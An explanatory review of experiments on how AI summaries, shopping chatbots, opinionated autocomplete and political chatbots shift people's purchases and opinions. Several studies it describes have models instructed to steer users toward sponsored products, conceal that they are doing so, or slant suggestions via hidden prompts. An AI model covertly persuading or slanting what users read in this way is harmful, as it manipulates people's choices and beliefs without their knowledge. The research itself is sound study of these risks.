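On average, the summaries moved purchase ratings by 0.6 points in the direction of their stance. The next table, based on the paper's regression results, shows how the estimated change varied with the type of summary and its position for someone whose initial rating was average.

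| When participants saw the summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 points up | 1.35 points down |
| After the reviews | 0.21 points up | 0.56 points down |

A negative summary that came first had more than four times the effect of a positive one. Some of this difference may come from the rating scale. Sellers write product descriptions to attract buyers, so many participants probably started with a fairly high rating. Someone who starts at four out of five can go up by only one point but down by three. The raw-milk study found no significant difference of this kind.

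Summaries had much more influence when people read them before the reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Wang and colleagues describe this as anchoring on the first source, which only the reviews could overcome. People may also have learned more from the reviews. A summary is useful to someone who has seen only a sales description, but it adds little for someone who has just read four customers' experiences. A more direct test of anchoring would compare the final ratings of people who saw the same summary and reviews in opposite orders. The published analysis instead compares how far ratings moved after each source.

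When the summary contradicted the reviews, the reviews moved purchase ratings by about 0.6 points more than the summary did. Wang and colleagues had predicted that people would side with the summary. Conflicting reviews led participants to change their purchase rating in 76% of cases, compared with 52% for conflicting summaries. When the summary and reviews agreed, they had about the same influence.

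The reversed summaries may have made the AI look less trustworthy than usual, because real Amazon summaries tend to be more measured. But the experiment required everyone to view the reviews. Shoppers who stop after the summary never see the information that would have corrected it, and they may not look for it, since participants tended to underestimate how much the summaries had influenced them.

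### An assistant told to promote certain products

Besides summarising products, a shopping assistant can ask what someone wants and argue for a particular product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 regular eBook readers, who each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored, without telling most participants.

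One group used an ordinary search page, where sponsored books took the first two of every ten places. A second group used a chatbot that listed a sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. For a third group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, and for a fourth they also told it to hide that it was doing so. They used a fifth group to test warnings and labels. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ reliably between them.

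| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Points above the 20% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.4 |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 6.8 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 20.7 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 41.2 |

The persuasive chatbot beat the search page by 38.8 percentage points (*d* of about 1.0). Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no reliable difference alone, so the chatbot's arguments mattered far more than the format.

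Placing sponsored books first on the search page also had no detectable effect, unlike in the Expedia experiment. The margin of error allows for an increase of up to 6.5 points over chance, so a modest effect could still exist. People may also have found it easy to look through ten books, so being first may have brought little extra attention.

The persuasive chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about other books, and praised the sponsored books much more often. They also added warnings and reservations to their descriptions of the other books, or described them without enthusiasm. They rarely made up information. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had been cautious or unenthusiastic about the alternatives. Praise for a sponsored book was not linked to choosing it, but the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, so there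 was little variation to measure. The researchers did not randomly assign these tactics, so a chatbot may have used more of them with people who already seemed receptive.

The study let participants keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. Depending on the group, 30% to 39% kept the book, and the persuasive chatbots did not reliably change this share. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those who had only gone along with a suggestion should have been more likely to take the dollar.

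But these figures also mean that more than 60% of people preferred a dollar to a book, when the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. It is probably easy to steer people who care so little about which book they get. If about 35% of people keep their book, whether or not it is sponsored, then roughly 21 in 100 users of the persuasive chatbot end up with a sponsored book, compared with 8 in 100 users of the search page. That would still be a large difference in sales. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the eBooks and paid people the retail price instead, but participants had made their choices expecting a book.)

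After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had kept a book still wanted it.

The experiment did not include a chatbot that argued just as hard for the book that best matched the person's request. People often ask for a recommendation because they intend to follow it, so an honest chatbot might also have persuaded 60% of them. The harm from sponsorship depends on how much worse the sponsored product is than the one an honest chatbot would have recommended. In this experiment, the sponsored book was among the five that the chatbot's search tool found closest to each request, so the difference was probably small. It could be much larger for a loan or an expensive camera, although people might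 also check the advice more carefully before spending that much.

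## Does writing with an opinionated AI change the writer's own view?

The persuasive shopping chatbots argued openly for particular books, but a writing assistant can influence people less visibly, by suggesting how to finish their sentences. Suppose the parent joins an online discussion and types "I think raw milk". The assistant suggests, in grey text, "is a natural way to strengthen a child's immune system." She can press a key to accept these words, edit them, or keep typing her own. If every suggestion praises raw milk, praise becomes the easiest thing to write, even though nobody has tried to convince her.

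In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave the name *latent persuasion* to the influence a language model has when it makes some views easier to express than others, without an overt attempt to persuade. They compare it to a default option, which affects what people choose by being more convenient than the alternatives.

A parent writing a post about raw milk with an AI might, to save effort, keep a suggested sentence that praises raw milk even though she still distrusts it. Her post is not a reliable guide to what she believes, so researchers have to measure the writer's opinion separately from the text.

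### Giving an autocomplete assistant an opinion

A language model continues whatever text it receives, including text the writer doesn't see. Jakesch and colleagues placed a hidden prompt before each participant's text, with the question of whether social media is good for society and an instruction to explain why it is good or, for another group, why it is bad. The model then continued the participant's post as if it were part of that explanation, and the software removed the prompt before displaying the result.

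The first hidden instruction wasn't enough when a participant argued strongly for the other side, because the model tended to follow the writer. The researchers therefore inserted a second one just before the writer's last sentence to request one more sentence on the intended side. In a sample of the suggestions, independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences supported that side. The figure fell to 62% when the participant had already begun the sentence, presumably because the opening words limited how it could end.

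The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which newer models have since replaced. Suggestions appeared letter by letter, starting about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused. Writers could press the tab key to accept one word at a time, or another key to request a different suggestion. Training the model further on opinionated text produced the intended opinion less consistently than giving it a couple of lines of hidden instructions.

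### What people wrote, and what they said afterwards

The 1,506 participants, all US adults, replied to a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. About 500 had an assistant that favoured social media, about 500 had one that opposed it, and the control group had no assistant. Everyone wrote at least five sentences and then answered a survey that included the same question. Another 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence without knowing the writers' survey answers.

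People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. This probably means that the odds doubled (the share of sentences that take a side divided by the share that don't), not the share itself, because the figures come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds. The average scores also suggest this. Jakesch and colleagues scored each sentence as 1 if it called social media good, −1 if it called it bad and 0 otherwise. In the control group, 38% of sentences called social media bad. Doubling that share to 76% would have lowered the average score by at least 0.38, unless people had also written more in favour of social media, but the average moved by only about 0.29. Doubling the odds would give a share of about 55%, which is consistent with that smaller change.

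The next table uses this calculation for the posts. The survey figure of 40% is an estimate based on the published effect size and the bell-curve method.

| Measure | No assistant | Assistant on that side | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences calling social media good | 28% | about 44% | 16 |
| Sentences calling it bad | 38% | about 55% | 17 |
| Survey answers that it is good | 35% | 45% | 10 |
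| Survey answers that it is not good | 33% | about 40% | 7 |

In the survey, the favourable assistant had an effect of *d* = 0.22 and the critical one 0.19, both statistically significant. These effects are small, slightly below those of the one-sided health summaries on attitudes. The effect on the posts was much larger, at *d* = 0.5. Some of that gap may arise because a single survey question is a noisier measure of opinion than five or more sentences. But the gap also suggests that people wrote things with the assistant that they didn't fully adopt as their own.

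### Did people just take the easy option?

Participants earned $1.50 however long they took, so they had a reason to accept whatever appeared and finish quickly, but most did not. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Another 25% combined their own words with the model's, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while a tenth took more than three quarters of their post from them.

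Jakesch and colleagues also compared fast and slow writers. The assistant shifted the average score of the post by 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 (*d* = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes. The researchers conclude that convenience contributed to the effect but cannot explain all of it.

Comparing fast and slow writers is less informative than it looks, because accepting suggestions saves time. Someone who would have needed five minutes alone may count as a fast writer after accepting several sentences and finishing in two. The fast group will therefore contain many people who relied heavily on the assistant, even if they were no more careless than others. Slow writers may also have accepted a sentence or two without much thought.

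The survey is better evidence against convenience as an explanation, because a wish to finish quickly cannot directly explain why people's answers differed. Accepting a favourable sentence from the AI saves typing, but answering that social media is good takes as much effort as answering that it is bad.

In *Reactive Writers*, a later analysis of 1,291 of the same writing sessions, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found that people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds, compared with 72 seconds when the researchers simulated suggestions for the control group. The difference suggests that people spent at least another 37 seconds or so reading the suggestions and deciding what to do with them. The assistant may have saved them effort,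 but they did pay attention to what it wrote.

### What the first experiment left open

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the writing task, because they worried that asking earlier would make people feel committed to their first answer. These recollections also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. The assistant may have changed how people remembered their earlier views, as the researchers assume, or the groups may have differed slightly from the start. If they did, part of the small effect in the survey was already present before the writing task.

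Interruptions alone cannot explain the result, because both groups with slanted assistants used the same software and their opinions moved in opposite directions, ending about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The control group had no assistant, so comparing it with either slanted group combines the effect of the slant with the other effects of being interrupted by suggestions. A neutral assistant would mainly have shown whether each slanted assistant caused half of the gap.

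Demand effects also seem unlikely to explain much of the shift in opinion. The researchers placed other questions between the writing task and the main question about social media. Only about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked what the study was about.

It is harder to judge how far the result applies to other assistants. Jakesch and colleagues tested only one topic, which they chose because people had mixed views on it and were willing to think about it. They also gave the assistant a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do, and they expect most real assistants to have less definite opinions.

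Some evidence suggests that an assistant with no instructed opinion may push text toward neutrality. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote about whether money buys happiness. Among those who relied heavily on a language model, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, than among people who wrote alone. The researchers infer that these essays failed to express what the writers thought. If so, an assistant can change the text without necessarily changing the writer's opinion, so essays alone cannot show latent persuasion.

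The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes a hiring experiment that did include a neutral assistant. People used AI suggestions to write evaluations of two candidates, John and Jennifer. They offered Jennifer significantly less money than John when the suggestions about her were neutral or emphasised her warmth. When the suggestions described her as analytical and confident, the gap largely disappeared, and evaluators rated her as more competent. So the content of the suggestions affected a decision about pay as well as an opinion. But the evaluators may have treated "analytical" and "confident" as information about a stranger, much as voters did when a voice assistant told them about two unfamiliar Australians.

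### A larger test, with opinions measured in advance

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. Most participants did not notice the slant, and warnings about it did not help.

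In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about whether schools should use standardised tests. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), a news report that includes an interview with Williams-Ceci, describes three groups. One wrote without help. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. The third read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing alone. Afterwards, people who had used the assistant favoured testing by nearly half a point more, on a five-point scale, than those who had written without help.

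If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would be typical on a scale like this, the effect was a *d* of roughly 0.4, nearly twice the effect in the social media study. The newer model may have written more persuasive suggestions, or people may have had weaker opinions about testing than about social media, which most of them use, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to tell.

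In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 wrote the assistant's suggestions. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when a participant typed "In my view," the assistant continued by claiming that the death penalty is unconstitutional because it is cruel and unusual punishment.

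People who used the slanted assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its side, while the control group did not move. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 study's, because differences between people that existed before the task cannot explain a change in each person's own opinion. The long gap between the surveys also made it harder for participants to repeat their first answer from memory, or to connect the two surveys and guess the purpose.

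The new topics, which include familiar political disputes such as the death penalty and fracking, also show that latent persuasion isn't limited to the topic of social media. However, the assistant took a liberal position on some issues and a conservative one on others, and it seems to have taken only one side of each. On average, only about 270 people wrote about each issue, and the researchers then divided them between different versions of the task. The combined result across issues is therefore much firmer than any conclusion about a particular issue or political direction.

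The experiments measured opinions on issues, not votes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that it might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania to change an election's outcome, which is a reasonable point about close elections but not one the experiments tested.

The evidence also comes largely from one group of researchers. Four of the 2023 study's five authors worked on the 2026 experiments, and three worked on the later analysis of the writing sessions. Independent teams have not yet repeated the central political experiments, so a replication with their own software and topics would be useful.

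### Do the suggestions supply new arguments?

People may have changed their minds because the assistant gave them reasons they had not considered. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just used a slanted assistant to write about social media, and played back a recording of each person's writing session during the interview. One said they would not have thought of "misinformation" and "hate speech" without the suggestions. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

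The interviews also suggest how this happens. A writer normally pauses to search her memory for the next point. Here, a finished sentence appeared during the pause, and the writer began to judge whether she agreed with it instead of continuing her own thought. People often accepted suggestions readily, and some kept a sentence simply because it didn't contradict anything they wanted to say. They still felt in control because they could reject or edit every suggestion, but they could only judge the ideas the model offered, which came from one side.

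Two participants who disagreed with the assistant said its suggestions made them want to argue back. They kept their own stance, but the assistant influenced which point they argued about.

The writing sessions show a similar pattern. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's posts. Participants wrote about half of this text themselves, or 7.5% of all the text in the posts. Across all topics, each additional suggestion about a topic was associated with 4.4 more words on it, about two of which the participant had typed.

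These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. The model continues what the writer has already written, so someone who starts a paragraph about addiction will get more suggestions about addiction. Popular topics will also appear often in both suggestions and posts, even if neither affects the other. The comparison between people randomly assigned to opposite assistants is more reliable. In that comparison, the favourable assistant led people to write more about global connections, and the critical one led them to write more about bullying and loneliness.

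Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain the whole effect. They reason that if arguments had gradually convinced people, the posts should have become more slanted as the writing went on, but the posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. This pattern doesn't show whether or when the writers' opinions changed, because a writer who accepts a suggestion in the first sentence produces slanted text immediately, whatever she believes.

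The list of arguments in the 2026 study is a more useful comparison. Reading it shifted people's views less than the assistant did, so the information alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Still, a list differs from an assistant in more than the act of writing. The assistant offers an argument when the writer is looking for one, fits it to her current sentence, and may repeat it several times, whereas people can skim a list once and forget most of it. The assistant's extra effect could come from better timing and more careful reading, even if putting the arguments into their own essays made no difference to people's views.

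### Do people defer to a helper that seems expert?

In the 2023 study, 84% of participants agreed that the assistant was knowledgeable and had expertise when it shared their view. When it opposed their view, only 15% said it lacked expertise. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed thought the suggestions sounded like they came from someone who had researched the topic, and began accepting them without reading to the end.

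So deference may play a part, but we can't tell from these answers how large it is. Participants gave their ratings afterwards, as they did for trust in AI in the health-summary experiment, so convincing suggestions could have raised the ratings. The researchers did not vary how expert the assistant seemed. They could have told some participants that the suggestions came from a specialist system and others that the same suggestions came from a basic phone keyboard.

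Jakesch and colleagues use the expertise ratings to support a different idea, what they call *normative influence*, in which people adapt their views to win acceptance or meet others' expectations. But people can trust an expert without seeking the expert's approval. A patient, for example, may believe a doctor because the doctor is likely to be right. The participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to please the assistant, so if its apparent expertise mattered, it probably did so by making the claims more believable.

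### Do people come to believe what they have written?

According to *self-perception theory*, people without a firm opinion partly infer their views from what they have done. The parent would read her own post praising raw milk and conclude that she must favour it. *Cognitive dissonance theory* also predicts that she will change her opinion, because writing something she disagrees with makes her uncomfortable and changing her mind relieves the discomfort. She may also persuade herself by spending several minutes thinking of reasons on one side.

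Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested how writing without AI affects the writer's own view. Across 39 laboratories in 19 countries, they recruited 4,898 people, mostly students, and asked some to argue in writing for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. Others wrote about which further policies a university committee should consider. Everyone had up to five minutes to write.

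People who argued for the policy became 1.00 point more favourable to it than in an earlier session, compared with 0.47 points for those who wrote about something else (*d* = 0.31 for the difference). A few minutes of writing can therefore shift opinion at least as much as the assistant did in the 2023 study, even when the writer comes up with every argument.

The two tasks differ, however. Vaidis and colleagues told people to write only in favour of the policy, whereas the assistant let them write anything and raised the share of sentences on its side by about 16 points. If such a modest change in the text produced a *d* of around 0.2, writing may not account for the whole effect. The neutral essays also gave people no reason to think about tuition fees, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of writing the arguments from the effect of thinking about them.

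Vaidis and colleagues expected people to change their opinions more when reminded that they could refuse to write, because dissonance should be stronger when people choose freely. The reminder made no difference, and people who didn't receive it still moved by 0.97 points. Those who argued for the policy reported more discomfort than the others, which the researchers regard as evidence against self-perception, since self-perception doesn't involve discomfort. But the people who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy, so the discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the change. Self-persuasion fits these results at least as well as dissonance does.

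If people come to believe what they write, those who accept more of a writing assistant's suggestions should change their minds more. Jakesch and colleagues cite such a pattern, but participants who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its suggestions. Some of the apparent influence on heavy users may therefore reflect views they already held.

People who accepted no suggestions could show whether merely seeing them is enough to shift attitudes. Dolan reports that the shift in the first 2026 experiment occurred even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggested words. In the interview, Williams-Ceci makes the weaker claim that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could describe the average for everyone who had the assistant. If the average shift was 0.45 points and 30% of people did not move at all, the other 70% would have moved by about 0.64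 points on average. The overall average therefore doesn't show that seeing suggestions is enough.

Even if people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions did change their minds, their own writing could still be the reason. Some may have read a suggestion, deleted it and made the same point in different words, as several interviewees did.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed the experiments to identify the mechanism. It could still be dissonance, self-perception, or *biased scanning*, in which one side's arguments are easier to bring to mind after the task. The comparison with the list makes it likely that using the assistant has an effect beyond that of reading its arguments, but not that this extra effect comes from people inserting those arguments into their essays.

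A simple change to the software could test whether being able to insert an AI's suggestions shifts writers' opinions more than only seeing them. Two groups would see slanted suggestions under the same rules while they wrote, but only one group could insert them with the tab key. If that group's opinions changed more, the ease of inserting the model's words would be part of the cause. If both groups' opinions changed equally, seeing the arguments while writing would be enough to cause the change.

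## Can an accurate answer steer the person who asked?

A writing assistant's suggestions can all favor raw milk and contain nothing false, and a search page or a summary can be just as one-sided. A few true statements can mislead a reader as badly as a false one if she forgets about the arguments she doesn't see. If she allows for those arguments, she loses some information but has no reason to lean either way.

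### Ten true arguments

Suppose there are exactly ten arguments about whether raw milk does children more good than harm, five on each side. All ten are sound, and each one doubles the odds in favour of its side. A parent who starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) and reads all ten doubles the odds five times and halves them five times, so she ends up back at 50%.

Now suppose she reads a summary with four of the arguments for raw milk and one of those against. If she takes these five as representative, she doubles the odds four times and halves them once, reaching 8 to 1, or 89%. Every argument is accurate and she gives each one its proper weight, so her only mistake is overlooking that somebody chose which arguments to include.

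If she knows that the summary always contains four arguments for and one against, she should stay at 50%. The general rule is:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of seeing this mix if raw milk does more good ÷ chance of seeing it if raw milk does more harm)

The ratio in brackets is 8 for a random sample of arguments. For a summary with a fixed mix, both chances are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

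The summary should shift her belief much less if she even suspects that its arguments were selected. Suppose each argument has a two-thirds chance of supporting whichever side is right, which is equivalent to doubling the odds. A random sample of five then contains exactly four arguments for raw milk 33% of the time if raw milk does more good, and 4% of the time if it does more harm. A fixed mix contains four either way, so a lopsided summary is also evidence that the mix was fixed. If she initially thinks the summary is equally likely to be a random sample or a fixed mix, the two chances become 66% and 52%, and she should end up 56% confident that raw milk does more good, instead of 89%.

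### Reading something into silence

Economists have studied the same problem with sellers who can withhold information but aren't allowed to lie. Suppose an inspector grades every dairy from A to E, and each dairy decides whether to display its certificate. Dairies with an A will display it. Buyers then know that a dairy with nothing on display got a B at best, so dairies with a B gain by displaying theirs too, and so on down the grades. Buyers who treat a missing certificate as a bad sign end up learning every grade, even though disclosure is voluntary.

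Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether people who depend on such sources need them to compete. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed person may not need competition, but that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated one. According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, who restate part of this work, competing sources can reveal everything if at least one of them wants people to know the truth, whatever it is. Raw milk plausibly meets this condition, because health agencies want people to know if it is dangerous and dairy farmers want them to know if it is safe.

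But the parent may never hear from either of them if she reads one merged summary. She also knows less than the dairies' customers, who know that a certificate exists and which way each dairy would like to mislead them. She doesn't know how many arguments there are, and a language model's slant may come from its training rather than from anybody's interest, so she has no particular reason to treat a missing argument as evidence against raw milk.

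*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people correct for selection when they know how their information was selected. Participants in a University of Bonn laboratory estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and earned more for accurate estimates. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting. The control group also saw a rough version of each hidden number, 70 if it was below 100 and 130 if it was above.

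In one round, the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50, which average 110. People who guessed high saw only the first four, which average 130. They could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, so the best guess for each was 70 and the best estimate of the average was 110. The control group's average estimate was 109.8. People who had to allow for the missing numbers themselves gave an average estimate of 119.4, about halfway between the correct 110 and the 130 they would get by ignoring those numbers.

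Few people consistently corrected halfway for the missing numbers. About 60% were best described as either correcting fully or ignoring the missing numbers. An on-screen reminder to think about these numbers cut the error by about half, so many people had probably not thought of them. Practice with feedback made no difference.

Readers of a summary have a harder task than the participants in Bonn, because they don't know how its contents were selected or how much is missing. But they may already know something about the subject, or look elsewhere, which the participants could not do. Experiments with numbers test reasoning about selection cleanly, but they don't show how far a real summary moves a real opinion.

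### Two events in four versions

History suits such a test because writers can agree on the basic facts of an event and still tell it very differently. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,912 Americans to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front. In the strike, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The Front was a coalition of student groups whose protests led universities to set up departments of Ethnic Studies.

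One group read Wikipedia's entries, which the researchers had edited lightly to match the other texts in length. Another read GPT-4o's default summaries, for which the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher without giving it a political position. For the last two groups, the researchers first gave the model survey answers typical of a liberal or a conservative, so that it would write from that perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate.

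Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether teachers should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The last column of the table shows what each effect would mean where opinion is evenly divided, based on the bell-curve method.

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | *d* | Equivalent shift |
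|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – | – |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 6 points, liberal |
| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 11 points, liberal |
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 | 5 points, conservative |

The liberal and conservative summaries show that accurate texts can push opinions in either direction. Changing the direction took only a list of survey answers. After reading about the same two events, the two groups of readers differed by about 0.3 points, or roughly 0.4 in *d*. In Yale University's press release about the study, *AI's hidden bias* (2026), senior researcher Daniel Karell finds it unsettling that the companies that develop these models can shape people's opinions.

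The effect of the default summaries is less certain. With about 478 people in each group, chance would produce a difference this large roughly 3% of the time. When Shu and colleagues divided readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect in all three. That is hard to reconcile with an effect on the whole sample, which would have to come from at least one of these groups. By contrast, the liberal summaries shifted all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives.

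Each group also read only one text per event, eight texts in all. If the default account of the strike happened to contain one especially sympathetic sentence, that sentence could be responsible for much of the result. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give many similar events a liberal framing, including with a simpler instruction. This makes it less likely that the two default summaries were slanted by chance, but they were the only ones used to test the slant's effect on readers.

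### Better informed and more slanted

Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, also asked the same participants three factual questions about each event, all answerable from any of the texts. Readers of the default AI summaries answered more questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia (*d* = 0.48), so the average summary reader did better than about 68% of Wikipedia readers. This may be because the AI texts had shorter sentences and scored as easier to read.

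An earlier experiment with 193 people produced the same *d* of 0.48 when it compared ChatGPT with a blog post by experts. That comparison was less fair to the humans because the researchers had given ChatGPT the questions and answers and told it to cover them.

Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also remembered more than Wikipedia readers did. So people can learn more facts from a slanted text than from a plainer one and still come away with a different opinion. Both summaries contained the tested facts, so remembering them cannot explain why the two groups' opinions moved in opposite directions. The experiment shows that wording (framing) and the choice of which other facts to include (answer selection) can together shift opinion, but it doesn't separate their effects.

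### Chatbots with and without orders

Most research on AI persuasion uses models instructed to persuade. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes one such project, in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK took part in 91,000 conversations. This research shows what a determined operator could do, but it is weaker evidence about the slant people encounter when they simply ask a chatbot about an issue.

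Chatbots instructed to take a political side can have large effects on users' views. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to be liberal, conservative or neutral, then had 299 Republicans and Democrats discuss obscure political topics with it, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. On topics that liberals usually favour, the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one, among both Republicans and Democrats. On topics that conservatives usually favour, the liberal chatbot lowered support in both parties.

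Participants also played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget and revised it after getting the chatbot's feedback. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved about 8 percentage points of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal one moved about 8 points the other way. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so part of the shift came from people following advice they had requested.

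The slanted chatbots seem to have worked largely through framing. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the budget conversations and found no significant difference in persuasion techniques, such as repetition or appeals to authority, though it was close (*p* = 0.07). The chatbots differed much more clearly in emphasis. For example, the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. But the researchers did not vary emphasis separately from the rest of the conversation, so they cannot say how much of the effect it caused.

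*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model's default slant can shift voters' preferences. While Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee for the 2024 US presidential election, 695 registered voters discussed his and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody told the models to persuade, but all three tended to favour Biden. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after five exchanges, and Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4.

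Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This sounds like a bigger change because they counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter and anyone at exactly 50 as undecided, so a person who moved from 50 points to 51 added a whole vote to his lead. The lead grew by the equivalent of about 27 of the 695 participants going from undecided to Biden.

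Another 240 people wrote down their own thoughts on the candidates instead of using a chatbot. Users of the three models gave Biden between 1.5 and 2.3 more points than this control group did, so reflecting on politics alone did not cause the shift. However, the control group received no new information. An even-handed account of both men's policies might also have helped Biden, for instance if people knew less about his record than about Trump's.

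Comparing the models doesn't show whether their slant shifted people's views. Llama 3's answers favoured Biden most and had the smallest estimated effect overall, while GPT-4's favoured him least and had the largest, though the three estimates are too close to rank with any confidence. The order was reversed among people who started exactly neutral, with Llama 3 raising Biden's average to 57.0, Claude 3 raising it to 52.6, and GPT-4 having no significant effect. Potter and colleagues say they cannot tell which feature of the conversations moved people.

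Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested both default and instructed slant in one preregistered experiment. They first gave 43 models survey questions to see which leaned left or right on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans considered one proposal on each topic, usually after a three-minute chat with a model. Some models had instructions to argue for one side, while others had instructions only to stay on topic.

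Instructed models moved people toward their side by 10.6 percentage points more than uninstructed ones. The uninstructed models had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This is the best evidence so far that a short, ordinary conversation about a familiar policy does little to change people's stance on it.

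It doesn't show that default slant is harmless, because the uninstructed models may have shown very little slant. Only 50% of their conversations ended on the side that their survey answers predicted, compared with 60% for the instructed models. A model that answers a survey like a strong Democrat may still give a fairly even account when someone asks about gun control. The text that people read from the default summaries in the history experiment and the models in the Biden study did lean one way, and it had small effects. These results are compatible if the effect depends on the slant of the answer and not on the model's score on a political questionnaire.

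### Nothing neutral to compare with

Each of these effects is measured against a comparison, and none of the comparisons is a neutral answer. The last column of the table gives the main reason each comparison may overstate or understate the effect of slant.

| Study | Compared with | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Li | Results alternating between the two sides | Equal space may not match the evidence |
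| Xu and colleagues | The same search results without a summary | A summary also adds text to read |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Writing without an assistant | Any assistant interrupts and helps |
| Shu and colleagues | Wikipedia | Style and choice of facts differ too |
| Potter and colleagues | Writing down one's own thoughts | A conversation also adds information |
| Fisher and colleagues | A chatbot told to be neutral | The neutral chatbot moved people as well |

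Giving both sides equal space is fair only if the evidence is equally balanced. Suppose there are ten equally strong arguments about raw milk, eight of them warnings, and each doubles the odds for its side. A parent who started at 50% and read all ten would reach odds of 64 to 1 against raw milk. A page with two arguments on each side would look balanced, but it would leave her at 50%, unaware of what the evidence shows.

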